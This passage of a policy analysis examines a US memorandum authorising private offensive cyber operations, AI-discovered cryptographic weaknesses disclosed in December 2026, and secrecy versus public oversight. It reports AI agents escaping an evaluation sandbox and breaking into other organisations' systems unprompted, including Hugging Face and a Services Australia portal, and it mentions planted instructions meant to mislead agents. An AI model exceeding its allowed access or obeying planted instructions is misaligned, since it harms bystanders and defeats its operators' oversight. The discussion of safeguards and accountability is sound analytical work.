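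The main limits are public, but a classified annex governs how officials coordinate operations with other agencies and decide whether a group is a permitted target.

### The legal basis

The memorandum relies on an exemption in the anti-hacking law for lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by government agencies. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has directly decided whether the exemption covers a private company working for an agency. When the government has disrupted criminals' networks of hijacked computers, it has usually had a court's approval, the cooperation of foreign partners, or both. Whether these operations need a judge's approval probably depends on where they take place and what they do.

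IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) summarises an August panel at which Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, stressed that the memorandum creates no new legal powers and can't override existing statutes. Companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions exactly, and the US government can't protect them from foreign courts. Bailey said "they're buying a lot of risk without much protection." Companies may also lose some powers they have now, because certain laws let service providers defend their own networks but not act for the government.

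The companies also face legal questions about third-party lawsuits and whether their insurance would still apply. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* recommends that Congress give participants blanket protection for the first year and then reconsider. That would attract more companies but remove some of the pressure on them to be careful when the programme is least tested.

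### Who counts as a criminal group

The memorandum permits operations against any foreign group that commits "cyber-enabled crime" against the US government, Americans or American interests. It excludes any group that is "an institutional part of a foreign government" or "wholly operated" under a government's direction. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

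The word "wholly" matters as much as the presumption, because a group only partly under government direction remains a permitted target. A gang that spends nine months of the year on extortion and three on jobs for a spy agency would still qualify, even if those jobs were known with certainty. The memorandum's text is narrower than CSIS's reading, which is that it forbids operations against state-associated groups. Gary Corn, a former Cyber Command lawyer, told Cybersecurity Dive that many of the groups governments use as proxies don't work wholly under state direction.

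The memorandum doesn't define "cyber-enabled crime" either. Ransomware and online fraud surely qualify. Someone asked the August panel whether the programme could spy on foreign groups that try to influence American politics. Bailey couldn't rule it out, though he hoped existing law would forbid it.

### A gang that sometimes works for a spy agency

Suppose a gang in Russia encrypts an Ohio hospital's files for ransom, and its leader occasionally breaks into email accounts for the FSB, Russia's security service. Such arrangements exist. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026) notes that in 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with directing and protecting criminal hackers involved in a breach of Yahoo, and that one of the hackers also broke into systems for personal profit. The US Treasury has said that the alleged leader of Evil Corp,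 a cybercrime group, also worked for the FSB.

The hospital gives its records of the attack to a participating company, which proposes to wipe the gang's servers. The company must show that a foreign group committed the crime, but nobody has to show that the group is independent of the Russian government. An agency that knows the group is not independent has to present evidence, which it may be reluctant to do.

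The "gang" might really be an FSB unit using extortion as a cover, and the NSA might have intercepted messages that prove it. If the NSA shares them and officials then reject the plan, the company may guess why, and a leak could expose the NSA's source. The classified procedures may let an agency object without giving a reason. But if the NSA stays silent, or never intercepted the messages, the presumption stands and the directors can approve the plan.

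The company wipes the servers, and Russia discovers that Americans have attacked its security service. Everyone may have followed the rules. The company hit the target it was told to hit, so it hasn't clearly exceeded its limits or given the government a reason to take its bond. The directors applied the presumption as the president instructed. According to Corn, the United States is accountable under international law for a participating company's attacks, even those that break the programme's rules. Responsibility inside the United States is less clear. The Department of Homeland Security didn't answer when Defense One asked who would be responsible for a misidentified target.

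The gang may also have used a server hijacked from a German dentist. Wiping it would harm a bystander in an allied country, and Germany might treat the wiping as a crime.

Michael Daniel, who oversaw the equities process under Obama, sees a possible advantage in the presumption because Moscow would have to either let a known criminal group take the damage or object and risk revealing its ties to the group. He adds that the tactic works only if the United States chooses targets carefully, because hitting undercover Russian intelligence officers could have much greater consequences.

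CSIS thinks a requirement to prove a group's independence from any state could take months of intelligence work to meet, by which time the chance to act might have passed. It suggests instead that officials draw up a list of permitted targets and share the supporting intelligence with companies. The government would then check for state ties before a company had prepared a plan and stood to gain financially from its approval. The list would need regular review, since criminals change their names and their patrons.

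### Reports to the White House

The directors must report on the programme's status within 180 days (by 8 February 2027) and every year after that. The reports go to the president's homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director, both White House officials. The public text requires no report to Congress. When a company reports a mistake, the centre must tell the Justice Department, whose director may have approved the operation.

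Other laws fill only part of this gap. The intelligence committees must still hear about significant intelligence activities, but the 48-hour notice for sensitive military cyber operations applies only to the armed forces, and the covert-action rules exempt traditional law enforcement. If a company carried out an operation for the Justice Department, Congress might therefore not hear about it promptly, even if Cyber Command would have had to report the same operation within 48 hours. CSIS asks whether the homeland security, judiciary or intelligence committees would be responsible for oversight, and warns that some matters could be left without any committee overseeing them.

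The directors had until 11 October to establish the operating procedures. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still working to fill the programme's leadership posts and hadn't settled how to pay or protect the companies. The government doesn't appear to have published the procedures since, or announced a contract or an operation. The directors can only approve operations that comply with the procedures, so the programme can't properly begin until officials adopt them, which they could do in secret.

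### What AI agents add

The memorandum doesn't mention AI agents. It directs the centre to use automation to "streamline Program elements", which could mean sorting proposals or running attacks. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the text doesn't rule agents out, and says the administration is likely to be open to companies using them.

An incident in July 2026 showed why that matters. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including a prototype meant only for internal use. It had tried to confine them to a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from outside systems. While pursuing a narrow evaluation task, the models got out, exploited numerous zero-day vulnerabilities and, without being told to, broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

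That was a test, and a company could choose a better-behaved model for a real operation. But OpenAI had at least tried to restrict internet access during the test, and an agent sent to wipe a gang's servers needs that access. Only its instructions, its training and any controls the operators have added would keep it away from other networks. The gang could also try to mislead it, for example by leaving false instructions on a server for it to read.

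A director who approves a plan in writing can't approve steps that an AI agent invents later. The company must stop when it "discovers" that it has exceeded its limits, but an agent could break into several more systems before anyone notices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that companies could incur lawsuits or lose their bonds "at machine speed". Cooper and Chertoff add that an agent that bypasses its limits is by definition outside government supervision, and the company's legal protection depends on that supervision.

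Agents would probably also find new flaws in ordinary software while looking for a way into a gang's systems. The memorandum has no specific rule for these flaws. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process exempts flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements, so the terms of a company's contract might determine whether the board ever considers telling the software's maker.

Just Security proposes eight safeguards for any use of AI in the programme:

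- Test each system on realistic simulated networks before using it.
- Have senior officials certify that it is fit for use and political leaders certify that its use is appropriate, and give Congress each decision with the reasons.
- Monitor it in real time.
- Build in ways to restrict it or shut it down, and train operators to use them.
- Keep detailed logs that nobody can alter.
- Limit targets to those where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
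- Increase the penalties for companies that are negligent, reckless or in breach of contract.
- Tell Congress when a system exceeds its limits, and tell the public as much as possible.

The notices to Congress would change the programme most, because the public text has nothing like them. Monitoring and shutdown controls would have helped in July, but in a covert operation an agent's regular contact with its operators could expose it. Testing doesn't carry that risk, though even a good simulation won't include every hospital or foreign company an agent might come across.

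### Capacity and speed against escalation and profit

Supporters point to the scale of cybercrime, which the White House says caused Americans more than $20 billion in direct losses last year. The government's own hackers are also busy with foreign states. Companies often see an attack first, and some already run large, lawful operations against criminals, as Microsoft does through its Digital Crimes Unit. CSIS thinks companies could add the most speed and scale against ransomware groups, high-volume fraudsters and the scam compounds of East Asia. It also hopes contracts for small firms will help the United States compete with China's network of private hacking suppliers.

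Jason Healey, whose estimate of the government's stockpile of software flaws is the best known, now supports trying out authorised private cyber operations, provided there are very specific criteria to show whether they are making things better or worse. He says he would have "hated this idea ten or fifteen years ago", when he thought the government could still put defence first.

Governments may find it hard to save time by hiring companies. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosted the August panel, points out that a company with more freedom is more likely to disrupt a government operation, such as an investigation that is about to lead to charges. Checking each plan with other agencies prevents this but uses up the time saved. The military and the intelligence agencies will also hesitate to tell a contractor which servers they are already inside.

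Running more operations makes a mistake in attribution more likely. If officials were wrong about 2% of targets because a foreign state secretly ran them, and the errors were independent, fifty operations would have a 64% chance of hitting at least one such target (1 − 0.98^50). The real error rate is unknown. Jason Kikta, a former Cyber Command official, calls it "farcical" to think that companies could identify attackers better than the NSA. The programme doesn't require them to, because agencies can correct a company's proposal, but the presumption lets a plan go ahead when the agencies have nothing clear to contribute.

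Such a mistake could lead a foreign government to retaliate against the company or its staff. Erica Lonergan, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, worries that the programme could lead to private attacks directly on foreign states. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, thinks such operations are essentially a job for government and objects that they would often pass through systems in other countries.

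Kikta also objects to the profit motive, calling the memorandum "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats", according to CyberScoop's *Trump turns to private sector in offensive hacking operations memo*. Companies that earn money from operations have a reason to find more targets and to describe them as dangerous. The memorandum also doesn't stop a bank that supplies leads from paying the company to propose an attack on the gang that robbed it. Officials would still decide, but they would rely partly on evidence from a company paid by two customers who both wanted the operation to go ahead.

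CSIS recommends starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This would be a good test of Healey's condition, because officials could compare the money recovered with what the companies charged. Wiping a server is much harder to assess, since the criminals may rent another one the next day. The memorandum does not require the directors to publish the results of either kind of operation.

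## The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

In 2026, unreleased AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. No single company can correct these weaknesses the way a software maker can correct a mistake in its own program. The two companies consulted the US government about what to tell everyone else. By 6 December they had not said which encryption methods the weaknesses affect.

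### A week of warnings

Computers use cryptography to agree on secret keys over a public network and to prove their identity with digital signatures. Most do both with RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve them, though nobody has built one yet. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards, has therefore approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

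On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice methods. A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had seen the results in advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that using the attack on NIST's standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible.

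Two days later, in a separate warning, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director said the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies had consulted the companies in making that assessment. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple and Google, endorsed the call to upgrade.

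British officials confirmed the discovery on Thursday. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calling it "new" and "valid". The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse said that questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

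The Financial Times named the two companies the same day, and they confirmed the report on Saturday 5 December in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. By the time the White House circulated the statement, Bitcoin had fallen sharply and shares in security companies had risen sharply, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

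### What is still secret

| Question | Public answer by 6 December |
|---|---|
| When did the companies find the weaknesses? | "In recent months"; they withhold exact dates |
| Which methods are affected? | Some in current use; no names |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
| Do they need a quantum computer? | Not stated |
| Do they weaken the methods or defeat them? | Not stated |
| How urgent is the danger? | No immediate threat to the public |

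Outsiders have looked for clues about the discovery in the NSA's guidance, which told operators to remove several methods that the agency doesn't approve for national security systems. Some are widely used to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency didn't say anyone had broken these methods, and that it suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that doesn't need a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects these accounts and warns that they may not be based on inside knowledge.

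Even if Schneier's source is right, there may be no immediate danger, because cryptographers call a method broken when an attack needs clearly less work than its designers intended. The best publicly known attack on P-256 with an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps. If the new attack took 2^100 steps, a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If somebody later improved the attack to 2^70 steps, the same machine would need about 20 minutes. The figures for the new attack and the machine are invented, but they show how an assessment of "no immediate threat" could become false within a year.

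Only some of the people involved in deciding what to disclose are known. The companies say they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", but they do not say who made the final decision. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, received a briefing before the public disclosure. Britain was told too, but Whitehouse's answers suggest that it did not control the disclosure. NIST's only statement that week, on 3 December, named no affected methods. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

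### Why Anthropic could publish its July attacks

Anthropic had published attacks on cryptography before. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) described two that Mythos Preview had developed for about $100,000 each.

The first attack was against HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. In about 60 hours, Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that human reviewers had missed for two years. Recovering a key for the smallest version had seemed to need about 2^64 steps. Using the symmetry, it needs about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling HAWK's key size would restore its strength but remove much of the efficiency that made it appealing. No production system used HAWK, so no one needed time to replace it.

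The second attack was on a reduced form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects data once two computers share a key. The version of AES that Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only if three are removed. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack on seven rounds, but the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a million billion years. Researchers study such weakened versions to judge the full cipher's safety margin.

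Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and then released both papers in full. Publication let other people check the work. The HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is far too large to run, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

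In the same post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found an attack that would immediately affect systems in use, and thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. When the companies found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, government and industry took part in the decision, but there is little public sign that academia did.

### Why mathematics is harder to repair than code

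OpenBSD's developers could fix the flaw that Mythos found by changing their own code. No single group can do the same for elliptic curves, because thousands of makers have built them into browsers, phones, bank machines, cars and industrial equipment, and each must replace them separately. Two computers can use a new method only when both support it, so a maker that switches early often has to keep supporting the old one for everybody else. Some devices have elliptic curves built into their hardware and will need new parts.

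Governments had planned for this to take years. An executive order President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 to replace key-agreement methods in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace digital signatures in those systems, and until 2035 to finish everything else. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030 and did not change that date in December. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Their earlier date is weak evidence about the attack itself. They may consider the danger more pressing than the official dates imply, but they also have newer systems than most governments and unusually valuable secrets.

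The replacements carry some risk too. Anthropic said its November results lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices NIST's main standards use. CIRG still recommends continuing the move to them, because a quantum computer could break today's methods with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. It encourages users to combine two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and to build systems in which a failed method can be replaced quickly.

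A later upgrade also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read when they can. Suppose a clinic sends a patient's file in 2029 that should stay private until 2049. If a practical attack on the old method appears in 2035, anyone who copied the file can read it 14 years too early, even if the clinic upgraded in 2030. Signatures are less exposed because forging one usually helps only while somebody still accepts the old method, which is a good reason to replace key agreement first.

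### Who gains and who loses during the delay

A secret weakness in a common cryptographic method could be more useful to an intelligence agency than a flaw in any one program, because it might let the agency read years of stored foreign messages. The NSA would want to keep the method of attack from rivals for as long as possible, but it also has to protect American networks that may use the same mathematics. Its public warning gave the agency's defensive side at least part of what it would want, even though the warning will push some foreign targets to upgrade. Because the details remain secret, the agency still has time to exploit targets that are slower to upgrade. The companies haven't said whether the NSA received the full attacks, and no public rule forbids the agency from using them for espionage.

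A bank mostly needs to know what to replace first. Many of its secrets, such as one-time payment codes, lose their value within minutes, but a forged signature on a payment instruction or software update could do great damage once an attack became practical. Without knowing which algorithms are affected, the bank has to treat every use of RSA and elliptic curves as suspect, as Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised in a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). That could mean thousands of systems, and if only one family of curves is affected, the bank may spend its first year on the wrong ones. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade costs more than a planned one and can cause outages.

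Allied governments depend on what Washington chooses to share. Britain received a classified briefing and could tell its public that the discovery was real. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the NSA that the danger was neither imminent nor widespread, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Whitehouse did not say whether British cryptographers had tested the attack themselves or relied on the American account. Allies without a briefing have only the press releases, even though foreign agencies, including American ones, may have recorded their diplomatic messages.

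The official reassurance is least useful to a foreign dissident. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to exploit the discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security". That is good news for most people with a bank account, but a dissident's main adversary is a state. If her government has recorded her messages since 2024 and learns to read them in 2032, it could identify sources who still live in the country. She can't recall those messages, but she can send new ones with safer software, such as Signal or Apple's iMessage, which already use post-quantum protection. To know she should switch, she needs to know that her current app is a risk. An early warning that named the affected methods would help her more than it would help a bank, which can pay consultants to upgrade everything.

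### Whether the equities process applies

Soghoian thinks the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. But its published charter directs agencies to tell the NSA about flaws in cryptographic functions that the NSA has certified or approved, and the NSA then submits them to the board. "Function" could equally mean a particular product or the mathematics inside it. The passage may also not apply if the affected methods are the ones that the NSA told operators to remove in December, because those lack NSA approval for national security systems.

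The process suits a company's own discovery even less well. The charter binds agencies, so Anthropic and OpenAI had no duty to submit anything. Their report to the government could have brought the weaknesses before the board, unless an agreement exempted them, but the joint statement doesn't mention the process. Even if the board met, it couldn't decide alone whether to keep the weaknesses secret, because the companies already knew about them and could publish them. There was also no single maker to notify.

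The board could still decide whether US agencies may use the weaknesses until everyone has upgraded. That decision would matter to the bank and the dissident, but the public cannot tell whether anyone has made it.

The government has other ways to influence what a company publishes. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Nobody has reported that it threatened anything similar over the cryptographic findings, and the companies had their own good reasons to be careful. But after the June order, a company may not feel entirely free to disagree with the government about what to disclose.

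### Earlier secrets about cryptography

In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the NSA. By 1974 IBM's team knew of differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out the key from how the results differ. The team strengthened DES against it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept its reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because the technique worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries.

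Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990. Outsiders could then see that some design choices they had suspected of hiding a back door had made DES stronger. The secrecy had protected DES but left designers elsewhere unprepared. Researchers soon used the same technique to break FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telecoms company NTT had published in 1987. Critics were right, however, that DES's key was too short. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in less than three days.

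That secret lasted about 16 years at a time when few people outside government worked on the subject. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. They haven't said whether they found the same ones, but the timing suggests that a third group with a similar model could find weaknesses too, fairly soon.

The NSA also once tried reviewing other people's research before publication. In 1977 an NSA employee alarmed academics by warning a professional society that publishing cryptography papers might break arms-export rules. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a compromise in which researchers would voluntarily send their papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes but not impose them. George Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary and a danger to research. The government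 had briefly made his own patent application secret in 1978. The NSA reviewed papers on this voluntary basis in the early 1980s, and open research kept growing.

The consultation in 2026 is also voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI have more to lose by refusing than a professor in 1981, who usually had one paper at stake. Both companies sell models to the government and need its cooperation. They also control the models that made the discoveries, so the government has fewer people to persuade.

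### The case for a coordinated delay

Publishing the attacks now would make them available to every hostile agency years before most organisations could upgrade. A rival laboratory could work out where to point its models from the names of the affected methods alone, and in mathematics it helps a great deal to know that a solution exists. Delaying publication also gives large providers time to upgrade services for millions of people who will never read an advisory. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, so a few more years of work by browser makers and cloud companies could greatly reduce the harm from eventual publication.

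Former NSA official Rob Joyce called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. If he is right, a warning to upgrade gives most organisations enough to act on, even without technical details. The companies also point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is a strong reason to upgrade quickly but also limits how long secrecy can work. If foreign laboratories are likely to find the weaknesses anyway, withholding the details will eventually protect only those who have used the time to upgrade. Everyone else will still not know which methods an adversary can attack.

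### The case for letting outsiders check

The assurance that there is no immediate threat comes from two companies that found the weaknesses and from agencies that may want to use them. Outsiders have reason to be cautious about the NSA. In 2013, Edward Snowden's documents revealed that the agency had subverted Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating random numbers, so that it could easily decrypt supposedly secure communications (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022). Outside researchers had published an attack on the draft standard in March 2006, three months before NIST adopted it, and showed in 2007 that it could contain a back door. Despite these findings, NIST approved 73 products that included it between 2008 and 2013, according to *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards* (Bernstein, 2022).

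The claim of no immediate threat could be honest and still wrong, because it depends on how much computation the attack needs, who has that much, and how fast others could improve the attack. The companies could prove that an attack works by solving a public puzzle, without revealing the method, but this wouldn't prove that no better attack exists. Experts would have to study the method to judge that. Meanwhile, the companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This makes misuse harder, but may also stop independent cryptographers from using the best tools to check the claim.

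Silence also had drawbacks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes how a lack of information led to rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Officials could deny the rumours but couldn't give the evidence that would have ended them.

A small independent review could answer much of this objection without publishing the attacks. Anthropic gave its lattice results to several of CIRG's members two weeks before releasing them, and the group then publicly explained what the attack could and couldn't do. Advising on how to disclose a break is part of CIRG's stated purpose. Its members could examine the withheld findings in confidence, report roughly how much computation the attacks need, and say whether they agree that there is no immediate threat. The review would reassure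 people only if the members were free to say they disagreed and the government didn't choose them or edit their conclusion.

The companies could also set a date for disclosure, which their joint statement lacks. Google's Project Zero gives software makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, but 90 days would be far too short here. Anthropic and OpenAI could promise to name the affected methods once their own upgrade is complete in 2027, and to publish the attacks when an outside panel judges that most important systems have moved off those methods. A fixed date for the names would give slower organisations a deadline and limit how long an intelligence agency could benefit from their ignorance.

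## The arguments for and against public scrutiny

The public knows that a commonly used cryptographic method is weaker than people had thought, but not which one. Before 2014 the public didn't know that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process existed, so nobody outside government could object to how it worked or ask a court or a member of Congress to investigate.

### Known secrets and hidden ones

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls a secret shallow if outsiders know that officials are withholding something, and deep if a small group of similar officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. By these definitions, the unnamed method would be a shallow secret and the existence of the equities process before 2014 a deep one. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

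The difference matters because most legal tools for opening up government depend on somebody asking. A journalist using the Freedom of Information Act has to describe the records, and a plaintiff has to tell the court what the government did. Neither can do so if they have no idea the secret exists. Deep secrets may also leak more dramatically. An official who objects to a widely known programme can argue with colleagues across government, but one who objects to a deep secret may have nobody to turn to except a newspaper. Pozen thinks this helps explain why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, telephoned the *New York Times* about a hidden surveillance programme under President George W. Bush.

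Pozen concludes that governments have good arguments for keeping secrets but seldom for keeping deep ones. He considers a deep secret less objectionable in a crisis, if officials have clear authority and narrow aims and acknowledge what they did as soon as they can. Jenny-Brooke Condon, another law professor, warns that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct. Knowing that a secret exists can be of little help. Newspapers have reported the NSA's classified contract with Anthropic and some of its terms, for example, but no outsider can check whether the agency keeps to them.

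### What the case for scrutiny supports

Suppose officials are deciding whether to keep secret a flaw in software that hospitals use, so that they can exploit it to gather intelligence. Patients will bear part of the risk if somebody else finds the flaw, so it seems fair to give them a say. But asking them would reveal the flaw, and officials could then no longer choose to keep it secret. The same problem prevents officials from consulting the people whom the intelligence would protect, who also have a stake. The argument therefore supports giving the public a say in the rules for such decisions, and having someone represent those at risk when officials apply the rules.

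The American process represents hospitals poorly. The Department of Health and Human Services isn't one of the ten departments and agencies on the board. The charter lets other agencies take part if they show a stake in a flaw, but they must first learn that the flaw exists. Gaudion lists "inadequate players and perspectives" among the lingering concerns about the process. Foreign patients, including those in England whose appointments WannaCry disrupted, are represented even less well.

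Another argument for scrutiny is that an agency that keeps a flaw secret gets the intelligence, while other people's networks suffer most of the damage if a thief or a rival finds it. The agency may still act in good faith. The NSA told Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw in 2020, and GCHQ's defenders reported BlueKeep. Decisions would also be worse without the agency's hackers, who know better than anyone what a flaw is worth, but they shouldn't judge alone.

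Companies have similar incentives. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August, but Australia's prime minister said the company didn't notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Senator Ed Markey and other critics argue that AI companies have too much control over investigations of such break-ins, given their legal and financial interests.

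There is good evidence that outside review catches errors. In 2023 Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email after obtaining a Microsoft signing key, and Microsoft published a probable explanation of how they got it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, questioned the company repeatedly, and in March 2024 Microsoft corrected its account because it had not found the file that its explanation depended on. But outsiders also miss things, as HAWK's human reviewers did for two years. Even a correct warning is of little use if nobody with the power to act on it does so. When researchers warned that the Dual_EC_DRBG standard could hide a back door, NIST went on approving products that contained it.

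Secret rules, such as the NSA's threshold for covered models, also prevent the people they affect from contesting them. *Secret Law* (2018), an article on rules the US government withholds from the public, gives "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law" as its first principle for reform. Under this principle, people would at least know which subjects the secret rules cover. In *The Transparency Tax*, Woods (2018) finds that governments can be as open as possible about what the law requires while avoiding most of the usual drawbacks of transparency.

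This argument is weaker for rules that bind only officials, such as a president's limits on what the Secretary of Defense may approve. Publishing those rules can help adversaries. A gang that knew American hackers would never touch a hospital's network might hide its servers there. Still, the August 2026 memorandum on private cyber operations publicly rules out operations likely to kill or seriously injure someone, so the administration evidently thought it could reveal some limits safely.

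### A secret agency using an opaque system

Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box*, a 2025 book on national security and AI, that secrecy makes an intelligence agency a black box to outsiders, and that using an AI system whose workings are hard to understand adds a second black box inside the first. Even somebody with permission to see everything may then be unable to explain what happened.

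In the earlier example, an AI agent shuts down a fuel depot that serves hospitals as well as an army. An investigator with security clearance could read the agent's log and see every command, but the log might not show why the agent chose the depot over other targets, or whether it would make the same choice again.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, explains that the problem affects each overseer differently. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know how much autonomy a system had or whether it contributed to civilian harm, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also doubts that they will be eager to investigate, because both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China.

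The AI's opacity (the inner box) may be easier to deal with than the agency's secrecy (the outer box). Investigators can't read a human hacker's mind either, but they can rerun an AI agent's operation. If the agency has kept the model, its instructions and a realistic copy of the network, they can run the operation 100 times and count how often the agent attacks the depot. Even if it never does, the true rate could be about 3%, since an agent with that rate would avoid the depot in all 100 runs about 5% of the time (0.97^100). The test wouldn't explain the agent's choice, but it would help a commander decide whether to use the agent again. The agency's secrecy determines whether anyone independent can run it.

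Deeks considers whether technology companies could check the agencies. Patel was sceptical in July 2025 because the companies were pressing for wider use of AI in national security. Seven months later Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which shows that a company may object when its own business is at stake. But the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, so Patel's doubt about how far companies can constrain the government still looks reasonable.

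### What secrecy protects

Disclosing a cyber operation can harm much more than that operation. If the NSA reveals which flaw lets it read a foreign ministry's mail, the ministry can fix it. If a clerk inside the ministry helped the agency, she may go to prison. Other targets of the same tool will start checking their own systems, and rivals may copy the technique, as they did with EternalBlue.

Speed is also a concern, because a slow review can miss the chance to act. Pozen adds that officials may debate more honestly and change their minds more readily in private. But he points out that this requires them to hide only what they say, not the fact that they are meeting. The public knows that Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, for example, and those discussions seem to work well.

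Defenders of secrecy can also argue that the public already has representatives who know the secrets. Voters elect the president, and members of Congress's intelligence and defence committees may hear what voters can't. Pozen's work supports part of this argument. He thinks the variety of people who know a secret matters more than their number, and Congress includes members of another party who don't work for the president.

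In cyber operations, though, this representation is often limited. Congress usually hears about military operations after they happen, and as few as eight members may hear about the most sensitive covert actions. Voters also can't judge how well their representatives oversee these operations. A member who ignores a secret briefing loses no votes for it, because constituents don't know the briefing took place.

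The case for secrecy is strongest for targets, tools, human sources and unpatched flaws. It is much weaker for who decides, what criteria they use and whether anyone can appeal. For example, knowing that an American board decides by majority vote would not help a foreign ministry fix its mail server.

Totals need more care, because a detailed and frequent count can reveal a particular flaw. Suppose the government published a monthly count of the flaws it was keeping secret in each product. If the count for one product fell from three to two just after its maker had repaired a single serious flaw, foreign security staff would know which flaw to look for in their old records. They could learn almost nothing from a yearly total for all products, published after a delay of some months.

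Pozen suggests that Congress require the government to publish its general policy choices but not the details of particular cases. The public would learn what types of activity the government conducts, why, by what process and on what legal authority. For instance, the Pentagon could say whether its AI agents may enter a neutral country's network without asking a person first, but keep secret which networks they have entered.

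Deeks likewise wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI in decisions and how it will comply with international law. Patel warns that such statements could be boilerplate. Her example is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying what is appropriate or who decides. A published rule helps outsiders only if it is specific enough for them to recognise a breach.

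### Methods between secrecy and publicity

Governments can let some people see some facts at some point, and they have tried most of the ways of doing so.

| Method | What it reveals, and to whom | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The rules, to everyone | Targets may exploit known limits |
| Yearly totals | The scale of the activity, to everyone | Easy to misread without context |
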